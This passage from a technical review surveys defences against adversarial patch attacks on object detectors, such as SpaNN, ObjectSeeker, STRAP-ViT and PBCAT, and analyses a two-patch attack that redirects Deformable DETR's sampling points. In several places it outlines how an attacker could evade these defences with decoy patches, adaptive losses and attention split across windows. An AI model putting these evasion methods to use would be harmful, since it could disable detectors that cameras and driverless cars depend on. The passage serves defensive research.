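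The patches in the main test were not designed to get past any defence. The experimenters also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch against it too. They repeated published adaptive attacks on five of the defences and designed their own for the others. For NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, they added the defence's output to the patch's loss. For LGS, which detects abrupt changes, they rewarded smooth patches. PAD's segmentation step gives no usable gradient, so they required the patch to blend in with its surroundings.

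These attacks easily bypassed SAC and LGS, but PAD remained largely effective. DIFFender was less affected than NutNet, and the experimenters attribute this to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. They also rate Jedi and Z-Mask as relatively robust, because a patch with low entropy or weak activations does less damage.

This ranking may not hold for a source patch. PAD and DIFFender are hard to optimise against, but a better optimiser or a gradient-free search might find a patch that gets past them. The argument for Jedi and Z-Mask assumes that a patch with low entropy or activation is a weak attack. That may be true of patterns that hide people, but nobody has measured how much entropy or activation a patch needs to move sampling points.

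### SpaNN and an unknown number of patches

Many defences assume one patch per image or per object, and most use a fixed threshold to decide what counts as suspicious. Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed SpaNN to avoid both the assumption and the fixed threshold. It flags images that contain patches but doesn't remove the patches.

SpaNN takes the output of the detector's first convolutional layer and adds up its channels, which gives a single map $M$ of how strongly the network responds at each position. It then makes 20 black-and-white versions of this map. For each threshold $\beta$ from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, it marks every position where

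$$M_{ij} \geq \beta \cdot \max(M).$$

At $\beta = 0$ it marks everything, and at 0.95 it marks only the strongest responses. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups adjacent marked positions and discards those with too few neighbours.

For each threshold, SpaNN records four numbers: how many positions it marked, how many clusters they form, how spread out the clusters are on average, and how much that spread varies between clusters. This gives four curves with 20 points each. A small neural network turns the curves into a score between 0 and 1, and SpaNN reports an attack if the score is high enough.

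If the strongest response in a street scene is 10, SpaNN marks every position with a response of at least 3 when the threshold is 0.3. These might include hundreds of scattered positions on railings and leaves, most of which disappear at 0.6. If the scene contains a patch, a dense block may remain at 0.6 and 0.8, so the curves fall at higher thresholds and in a different way. Two patches leave two blocks, but the curves still differ from those of a clean image. An attacker who adjusts a patch to avoid detection at one threshold would still have to make the results at the other 19 look normal.

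Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN only on images with single-patch attacks, then tested it with one and two patches per object, using a natural-looking pattern that was not in its training data. Accuracy here is the percentage of images that a defence correctly identifies as clean or attacked, counting only attacks that succeeded. Half the images are clean and half are attacked, so guessing would give 50%.

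| Images and patches | SpaNN | Themis | NAPGuard | Jedi | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one | 90.15 | 87.88 | 65.91 | 68.94 | 67.42 |
| INRIA, two | 95.08 | 92.62 | 70.49 | 62.30 | 59.84 |
| PASCAL VOC, one | 86.13 | 80.45 | 56.68 | 65.15 | 57.61 |
| PASCAL VOC, two | 91.15 | 83.52 | 65.07 | 62.26 | 53.29 |

Like SpaNN, Themis looks for dense areas of strong response in the first layer, but it uses fixed thresholds. The experimenters adapted Themis, Jedi and ObjectSeeker to raise an alarm when their repair changed the detector's output. SpaNN's advantage over Themis on people is therefore small for successful attacks, but larger for failed ones, because SpaNN doesn't rely on a change in the output. With one patch on PASCAL VOC, SpaNN identified 84.78% of images correctly when the attacks had failed, compared with 74.97% for Themis.

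SpaNN was more accurate against two patches than against one, even though each of the two was half the size. Its running time does not depend on the number of patches. In a test with single patches, an adaptive attacker could lower SpaNN's detection rate, but the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than they escaped SpaNN.

The object detector in these tests was YOLOv2, a convolutional network. Deformable DETR's usual backbone, ResNet-50, also begins with a convolution, so SpaNN could in principle read its first layer. Byrd Victorica and colleagues did this on a ResNet-50 image classifier, where ImageNet accuracy was 96.66% with one patch, 96.64% with two and 97.33% with four. However, those patches covered a much larger share of the image than Alam and colleagues' did, and the small network that produces the score would need retraining for the detector. The same team's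 *Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes a defence for convolutional networks that handles any number of patches and also repairs the image.

### PatchBlock

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) is designed for small devices such as roadside cameras. It runs on the CPU while the detector uses the GPU. It cuts the image into windows of 50 by 50 pixels and measures how much each window's pixel values depend on those of its neighbours. An isolation forest, an outlier-detection algorithm, picks the most unusual 1% of windows. PatchBlock then simplifies these windows, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, by singular value decomposition, which breaks a block of pixels into a sum of simple patterns.

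Against a patch that hides people from YOLOv4, PatchBlock raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA, which includes frames with several patches. The test sets may have been tiny, since the INRIA scores match 2 and 13 people out of 14, and 17.07% on CASIA matches 7 out of 41. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might weaken the defence, but they don't report testing against one.

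The 1% limit could matter when there are several patches. If the windows don't overlap, an image of 768 by 768 pixels has about 225 of them, so PatchBlock would treat only two. This is just enough for a source patch and a target patch if each falls inside one window. An attacker could add a more conspicuous decoy patch so that PatchBlock treats it instead of one of the other two.

### Certified masking

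The defences described so far might fail against a pattern that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it, whatever the patch's pixel values.

ObjectSeeker gives such a proof for attacks that hide objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and ObjectSeeker blanks out one part at a time, which gives 120 masked images. The detector runs on all of them and on the original. If it finds an object in a masked image that it didn't find in the original, ObjectSeeker groups the matching boxes and adds one of them to the output.

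A single patch can't make a dog disappear from the final output, whatever the patch's pattern, if for every position the patch could take, some mask covers it completely and the detector still finds the dog in the rest of the picture. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the detector works inside. It would hold for a standalone patch against Deformable DETR, because blanked-out pixels can't move any sampling points. It doesn't rule out false boxes or cover objects that the detector can't recognise from the visible part.

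The argument fails with a second patch, because one mask must now cover both. In the example by Alam and colleagues, the patches are 32 by 32 pixels and sit at (100, 100) and (400, 400). A mask removes both only if they are on the same side of its line. The visible part is then a strip along one edge of the image, at most 100 pixels wide on the left or top and at most 336 on the right or bottom. None of these strips reaches the square between pixels 100 and 432, which makes up 19% of the image, so any mask that leaves a dog inside that square visible also leaves at least one patch visible. If the patches are in opposite corners, the square fills the whole image and no mask removes both.

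The ObjectSeeker paper presents a two-patch version as a proof of concept. According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, this version needs heavy computation and, unlike the regular one, has to make assumptions about the patches. Applying every pair of the 120 masks, for example, would require 7,140 masked images. At Deformable DETR's speed of 19 images per second, that would take more than 6 minutes, compared with about 6 seconds for 120 images.

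In the 2025 benchmark, YOLOv3 defended by ObjectSeeker had an AP of 69.16 against one patch and 68.91 against two. Only DetectorGuard, the other certified defence, had a smaller drop in AP from one patch to two. NutNet's AP against two patches was still much higher than ObjectSeeker's, at 84.04. The benchmark gives no ObjectSeeker result for three patches.

Most other work on provable or built-in protection against several patches concerns image classifiers. PatchCleanser uses masks that together cover every possible position of a patch. ViP, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe, masks two separate areas at once and raises an alarm if any two masked images produce different labels. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) builds a median filter into a transformer to resist several patches. None of these methods carries over directly to a detector, which must find many objects instead of choosing one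 label.

### When a defence removes only one of the two patches

In the collaborative attack, unlike one that uses copies of the same patch, the effect of removing only some patches depends on which patch is left. No published experiment tests this, so the analysis below is inferred from how the attack works.

Suppose a defence finds each patch in 80% of images, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the other:

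| Patches removed | Share of images | What the detector still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | Two filled squares |
| Target only | 16% | Redirection to a filled square |
| Source only | 16% | The harmful pattern without redirection |
| Neither | 4% | The complete attack |

If the defence removes only the target patch, the source patch still moves the sampling points to the target's position. The source patch was optimised with the same losses as in the inward pointer attack, so what remains is essentially that attack, which cut AP on COCO by more than half when it used several patches. A single small source patch would probably do less, since the pointer attacks needed larger patches. Unlike in the inward pointer attack, the queries now read a black or repainted square instead of ordinary scenery. A plain square contains no information about the queries' own surroundings, so removing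 the target patch wouldn't restore the information they lost.

If the defence removes only the source patch, the sampling points should return roughly to their normal positions, and few distant queries will sample the target patch. The target patch then resembles an ordinary small patch in the background. It could have little effect, or it could still disrupt the detection of nearby objects. Its effect can't be quantified without measuring the target patch alone.

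A removal defence should probably give priority to the source patch. An attacker who knows this could optimise only the source patch to escape detection and leave the target patch conspicuous. The defence would then remove the target patch and report a success, but much of the damage might continue.

Covering part of the source patch may be enough to stop the attack, since Cheng and colleagues found that covering a small part of an ordinary patch can undo much of its effect. Alam and colleagues don't describe training their source patches to withstand partial covering, so these may be just as fragile. Cheng and colleagues' block-erasing training would probably fix this weakness.

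Raising an alarm when an image contains a patch is easier than removing every patch. If an attack uses two patches and a defence has an independent 80% chance of detecting each, it can remove both in 64% of images, but it can raise an alarm in 96% because it only needs to detect one. Splitting an attack into two patches therefore makes it harder to remove completely but easier to detect. An alarm might work better for a system that can switch to another sensor or call a person, but a driverless car that needs a usable picture in every frame can't rely on an alarm alone.

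With several cameras, a repair also has to succeed in every view. On Wildtrack, source and target patches worked when they appeared in different cameras' views, so a source patch that a defence misses in one view could still affect how the detector combines the others.

An experimenter could test this by limiting the finished pair of patches to valid colours, running it through each defence, recording which patches the defence removed, and reporting AP separately for the four cases in the table.

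### Whether very small patches escape

Most tests of removal defences use larger patches than the collaborative attack does. Byrd Victorica and colleagues scaled their single patches to 20% of a person's box. The benchmark's test of patches that create false detections of people used patches 30 to 80 pixels wide in 416 by 416 images. The largest patch in Alam and colleagues' COCO experiments was 48 pixels wide in a 768 by 768 image, which is equivalent to 26 pixels at the benchmark's scale. The smallest would be 6 or 7 pixels wide at that scale. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* suggests that patches of 8 by 8 pixels could work as well, though it gives no score for that size.

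A defence that measures entropy can miss a small patch if its window is too large. For example, a patch of 12 by 12 pixels on a plain wall fills only 5.8% of a 50 by 50 window. Even if all 144 patch pixels have different values, the window's entropy is only about 0.7 bits, whereas a window full of grass could have several bits. The defence would therefore flag the grass before the patch. A 12 by 12 window covering the same patch exactly would have an entropy of 7.2 bits and stand out clearly.

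SpaNN might have similar trouble. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a typical 224 by 224 ImageNet input, but only 0.17% of a 768 by 768 image. The patch would still cover about 16 by 16 positions in ResNet-50's first layer, which is easily enough to form a cluster. An 8 by 8 patch would cover about 4 by 4 positions, which could also form a cluster, but so could many ordinary details, such as a distant traffic light.

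The benchmark confirms that defences locate small patches less accurately. The detectors' AP after the defence was still higher with small patches than with large ones, probably because a small patch does less harm when a defence misses it. This may not hold for the collaborative attack, which reduced AP to 0 even with patches below the largest size, so a smaller patch that the defence misses could still disable the detector. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, which presents a newer removal defence, also lists tiny patches among the cases that earlier defences handle poorly.

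Small patches could still be detected, however. Alam and colleagues put no limit on how far the colours could change and don't mention rewarding smoothness, which the benchmark's patches were optimised for. Their patches may therefore have much sharper edges and stronger contrasts than the benchmark's, which LGS or a version of Jedi with small windows could pick up. But a defence that removes every unusual region smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, COCO's threshold for small objects, would also remove some of the distant people, birds and traffic lights that the detector is supposed to find.

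## Defences that act on attention or on training

Removal defences clean the image before the detector runs. Other defences look for unusual tokens or attention inside the model, or change its training so that patches do less harm. Alam and colleagues (2023) favour defences of this second kind and propose adversarial training and constraints on the attention mechanism, but leave both to future work. Nobody has yet tested such a defence against a source and target patch.

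### Unusual tokens in STRAP-ViT

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for image classifiers that looks for tokens with unusual statistics. It acts between the step that turns image tiles into tokens and the first attention layer, when a patch has affected only the tokens of the tiles it covers.

The defence applies a softmax to each token's feature vector, which gives a list of positive numbers $p$ that add up to 1. It compares $p$ with $q$, the average of such lists for the same position over a set of clean images. The token's score is

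$$s = \sqrt{H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(q)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are identical and never exceeds 0.69. If tokens had only two channels, with $q$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $p$ = (0.9, 0.1), the divergence would be 0.10 and the score 0.32.

STRAP-ViT then alters the highest-scoring tokens, usually two to eight out of about 200. It can cap the size of a token's vector, shrink and shift the vector, or pass it through another softmax. For each token, it picks one, two or all three of these operations at random and applies them in random order, which gives 15 possible sequences. The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a patch that survives the alteration.

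These are the accuracies on ImageNet with the ViT-B classifier and a single patch of 40 by 40 pixels:

| Attack | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial Patch | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| LAVAN | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| GDPA | 31.9% | 77.2% |

Against Adversarial Patch, the attack of Brown and colleagues, the paper lists 70.6% for Jedi.

The results for several patches are less reliable. The rows for two, three and four patches exactly repeat the single-patch GDPA rows, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Only the five-patch result is new, with accuracy rising from 3.1% to 73.4%. The settings also conflict with the paper's own rule that the altered tokens should cover at least half of the patch. Two patches of 40 by 40 pixels contain 3,200 pixels, but the four tokens the defence altered cover at most 1,024 of them, or 32%.

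Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They kept the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and trained the patch to stay effective under all three alterations. They report that this attack lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline.

All of these tests used classifiers, and Deformable DETR would be harder to protect in this way. Its convolutional backbone spreads a source patch's influence to many tokens before attention begins, so altering only the tokens under the patch would leave its effects on the other tokens in place. Testing would be needed to determine whether those effects are enough to move the sampling points.

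### Attention as a warning sign

An earlier defence, *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), detects attacked images but doesn't repair them. It hides random parts of the image, fills them in with an autoencoder trained on clean images, and runs the classifier on both versions. It then measures how much the attention maps differ between the two, and how much the token that determines the label differs. A large difference in either suggests an attack. Sun and colleagues tested it on classifiers, using three datasets of small images and attacks that included Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool. The better of the two measures separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly.

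They set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on 1% or 5% of clean images. Even at 1%, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce an average of 18 false alarms a minute, so a video system would have to combine evidence from several frames.

A more direct approach is to look for parts of an image that receive too much attention. Sun and colleagues describe one such defence, ARMRO, which masks tiles that have high attention scores in the middle layers of a classifier.

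*DetectViT* (2026) looks for agreement between attention heads. It targets backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a trigger in the image controls the output. In three attacks that used a patch as the trigger, all heads converged on the patch, and this agreement alone was enough to detect the attacks almost perfectly. It failed completely on a fainter trigger blended into the image. A different signal, how unevenly the heads concentrate their attention, caught 96% of those cases with 3% false alarms.

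Against the collaborative attack, a defence that masks the location the detector attends to most would probably remove the target patch but leave the source patch, which would still draw the sampling points away from the objects.

### Decoy patches

Attackers can also deliberately mislead this kind of defence. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) adds a second patch solely to change which tokens receive the most attention, while the original patch still causes the wrong label. The decoy's loss raises the attention on chosen tokens layer by layer and pushes them above the others in the ranking.

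Suppose a defence masks the four tokens with the most attention, and an ordinary patch covers all four. If a decoy makes four other tokens receive more attention than these, the defence masks those instead and leaves the patch untouched. A patch often needs attention to work, so lowering its rank could also weaken it. But the decoy only has to make other tokens rank higher, which can leave the patch with some attention.

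An attacker can optimise a decoy separately and add it to an existing patch attack. In experiments on ImageNet with several vision transformers and attacks, decoys moved the high attention scores away from the harmful region while much of the attack's effect remained. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention a token receives is a fundamentally limited guide to whether it is adversarial.

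The source patch redirects attention so that the detector gathers information from the wrong place, whereas a decoy redirects it so that the defence suppresses the wrong tokens. Removing the source patch should therefore weaken the collaborative attack itself, while removing a decoy would only expose the harmful patch to the defence.

An attacker could combine the two ideas by adding a decoy to a source and target patch. Against STRAP-ViT, the decoy wouldn't need to attract attention, because the defence ranks tokens by how unusual their statistics are. If the defence alters a fixed number of tokens, a sufficiently unusual decoy could account for all of them, leaving the other patches unaltered. Altering every token above a threshold would avoid this, but could damage more of a clean image. These experiments, too, used only classifiers, so nobody knows how well decoys work in deformable attention.

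### Training on patches with PBCAT

Adversarial training doesn't need to find the patch. It adds attacks to the training images and teaches the detector to give the right boxes anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta\otimes M),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the detector's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, $M$ is the mask that confines it to a patch, and $y$ is the correct boxes and labels. The inner step changes the pixels to raise the detection loss, and the outer step changes the weights to lower it.

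*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to detectors. During training on COCO, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position in its bounding box. The position varies because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. For a person whose box is 100 by 300 pixels, the patch is about 89 pixels wide. The method divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. Colours in those squares may change by up to 64 levels out of 255, and noise of up to 4 levels covers the whole image.

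To save time, *PBCAT* computes the gradients for both the pixels and the weights in one backward pass through the network. Its appendix reports that training DN-DETR, a transformer detector, took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 32 hours for training on noise alone.

The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 under attacks optimised against each trained detector. The COCO patches cover 1% to 5% of each object's box, and the INRIA patches hide people from the detector.

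| Detector and test | Standard training | Noise only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 18.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, INRIA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| FCOS, COCO | 17.6 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| FCOS, INRIA | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR, COCO | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| DN-DETR, INRIA | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

On INRIA, PBCAT did best with all three detectors. With Faster R-CNN, it also beat every removal defence in the comparison when the attacker knew the defence, including the best of them, Jedi, which scored 64.4. The paper's text names SAC as the best of these, but its table gives SAC only 57.1. But on COCO, PBCAT raised DN-DETR's score by only 0.7 points over training on noise alone. This small gain matters for the collaborative attack, which also uses small patches on COCO images.

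The faint noise is essential. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, it scored 35.4 under the INRIA attack, slightly below the standard detector's 37.3. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6. In a separate test with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

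Training for robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean INRIA images only from 96.2 to 95.4, but that test involves detecting only people, which is easier than the full COCO task. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) presents the training recipe that PBCAT builds on. In that paper's tests, training on noise lowered DN-DETR's average AP on clean COCO images from 41.4 to 31.8.

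The same tests suggest that the backbone contributes more to robustness than the parts of the network that follow it. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR reached similar scores under attack when they started from the same kind of hardened backbone. A source patch first influences distant tokens through the backbone, so a hardened backbone could weaken the attack if it lets less of that influence through. But the backbone experiments used whole-image noise that raised the detector's own loss, so they didn't test whether the sampling points would stay in place.

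None of the PBCAT detectors is known to use deformable attention. Li, Chen and Hu followed the original DN-DETR and used single-scale features, so their model probably used dense attention. PBCAT also places every training patch inside an object's box and uses it to raise the detection loss. The collaborative attack can place patches in the background, and it uses a different loss for the source patch.

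PBCAT could include source and target patches in training, but this would take more compute. Training normally saves compute by using one loss for the patch and the weights, so a single backward pass gives the gradients for both. A source patch would need another pass for the pointer loss. Training would also have to vary the positions of the two patches, or the detector might learn to resist redirection only towards the positions used in training.

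### New patches against a hardened detector

A detector trained on existing patches may still fail against patches optimised after its training. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested this with YOLOv10, which doesn't use deformable attention. They optimised a patch against the standard detector and trained a new detector on images with that patch. Then they optimised a patch against the new detector, and so on for five rounds of training.

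They compared four versions, which used either one or three new patches per round, with or without the patches from earlier rounds. In training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. For the tests, they optimised four more patches per round that the detectors had never trained on.

The detector's AP for people was 59 on clean images and 52 when grey squares covered part of some people. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no old ones, the test patches lowered AP by a further 10 points on average and 16 at most. Every hardened detector resisted the first round's patches better than the standard detector. But later patches were more harmful on average, and training only partly restored AP.

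Detectors also lost some earlier protection when training left out old patches. With three new patches per round, a detector generally did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the old patches in the training set fixed this. A defender who adds collaborative patches should therefore keep the ordinary ones too.

Bayer and colleagues used only one set of training parameters and one class, people, so stronger training might defend better. Different settings could also give the attacker stronger patches. Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise on a single consumer graphics card, far less computation than retraining a detector for 100 passes over COCO.

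Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* that training may also teach a detector to treat an adversarial pattern as evidence of a person, if such patterns often appear on people in the training images. Placing source and target patches in the background of those images could help prevent this, because the detector would learn that a strange pattern can appear where there is no object.

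### Limiting the sampling points

The most direct form of the constraint on attention that Alam and colleagues propose would limit the offsets, because the source patch works by making them unusually large.

Suppose each sampling point may lie at most four cells from its reference point, horizontally and vertically. In an image of 768 by 768 pixels, that is 32 pixels on the finest of Deformable DETR's four maps and 256 on the coarsest. If the target patch is in the middle of the image, 44% of the encoder's queries can reach its centre on the coarsest map, but only 0.7% can on the finest. Over all four maps, about 15% of the sampling points could reach it. This limit would also weaken the outward pointer attack, because only points near the edge could leave the image.

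This would weaken redirection but wouldn't isolate the target patch. The target's pattern could still spread from query to query through the encoder's layers, as the source patch's influence does, although passing through other tokens should dilute it.

The limit could also harm the detection of large objects. If the longest reach is 256 pixels, a token at the rear of a 600-pixel-wide bus can't read directly from the front and would have to get that information through other tokens. A looser limit would make the bus easier to detect, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to direct attention to the target patch. In the decoder that refines its boxes layer by layer, the offsets already scale with the size of the current box, so a limit of 4 would keep the points inside the box. An attacker might get around this by making the detector predict a larger box.

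A defender should train the detector with the limit in place. Adding it after training would move any points that normally lie beyond it, which could lower AP even without an attack.

Limiting the offsets also leaves the attention weights open to attack. Jayasundara and colleagues nearly disabled a deformable DINO detector with whole-image noise optimised only to corrupt the logits behind those weights, and they too leave defences to future work. Smoothing the weights is one possible remedy. Sun and colleagues report an earlier defence that did this by adding a temperature to the softmax of a classifier. If one of a head's 16 points has a logit of 5 and the rest have 0, it gets 91% of the weight. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces this to 45%.

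But smoothing can't help when all 16 points are on the target patch, because any set of weights then gathers the same pattern. Too much smoothing could even help the attacker, since one way Jayasundara and colleagues disabled the detector was by making the logits equal. A model trained with smoothed weights might perform better.

### An alarm for crowded regions

Instead of restricting the sampling points, a defender could monitor where they go. For a small window $u$ of the image, the share of a layer's attention that falls inside it is

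$$c(u)=\frac{1}{QH}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k} A_{hqk}\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_{hqk}\in u],$$

where the last sum covers all 16 points of a head, and the final factor is 1 if a point lies in the window and 0 if it doesn't. The detector computes all of these positions and weights anyway, so the check would take little extra time.

If the windows are 64 by 64 pixels, the image has 144 of them, and each gets 0.7% of the attention on average. A source patch that moved a tenth of the attention to one window would raise that window's share to about 11%. But a large object can also attract many sampling points. If a person fills half the picture and every query there puts an eighth of its attention on the face, the window with the face gets about 6%. A threshold between 6% and 11% would separate these two cases, but an attacker could divide the redirected attention among four target patches in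 different windows. Each of those windows would then get about 3%, less than the window with the face.

The position of the crowded window could help distinguish attacks from large objects. In a clean close-up, the detector should report a person around the face. If thousands of queries attend to a place where the detector reports nothing, an attack is more likely. This rule would miss an attack that creates a false box around the target patch.

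Agreement between heads, the signal used in *DetectViT*, may be even more useful. Deformable DETR's eight heads point in different directions at the start of training, but the inward pointer loss pulls them all to the same place. A query whose 128 sampling points form a tight cluster far from its own position would therefore be suspicious, even if few other queries sample from that place. It would be easy to check with a trained detector whether such clusters also form on clean images.

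Both signals would lead the defender to the target patch, but the source patch could be anywhere. To find it, a defender could cover one part of the image at a time and check when the sampling points return to normal. Checking 64 squares of 96 by 96 pixels would take about 3.4 seconds at Deformable DETR's speed of 19 images per second. That is too slow for every frame but acceptable after an alarm from a fixed camera. Detecting an outward pointer attack would need a different alarm, which counts the sampling points that leave the image.

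### Testing a defence against the pair

A useful test would start with the standard Deformable DETR and add one defence at a time: a limit on the offsets, an alarm, and training on source and target patches. Tests on COCO's 5,000 validation images would show how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The experimenters should report AP separately for small, medium and large objects, because a large drop on buses and close-ups could be missed in an average. For an alarm, they should first set the false-alarm rate on clean images and then measure how many attacks it detects.

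Running the existing patches against each defence would be only the first step. An adaptive attacker would optimise both patches again with the defence in place. Against the alarm, for example, the source patch could minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\max_u c(u)-\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker avoids it. The window count changes in jumps as points cross its border, so the attacker would need a smooth version of it to get a useful gradient. The attacker should also be free to choose the patches' positions, use several targets and add a decoy.

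For each attack, experimenters should record both AP and the share of sampling points that reach the target patch. If AP stays low after the points have returned to their usual places, the defence has stopped the redirection, but the patches are still lowering AP in another way.
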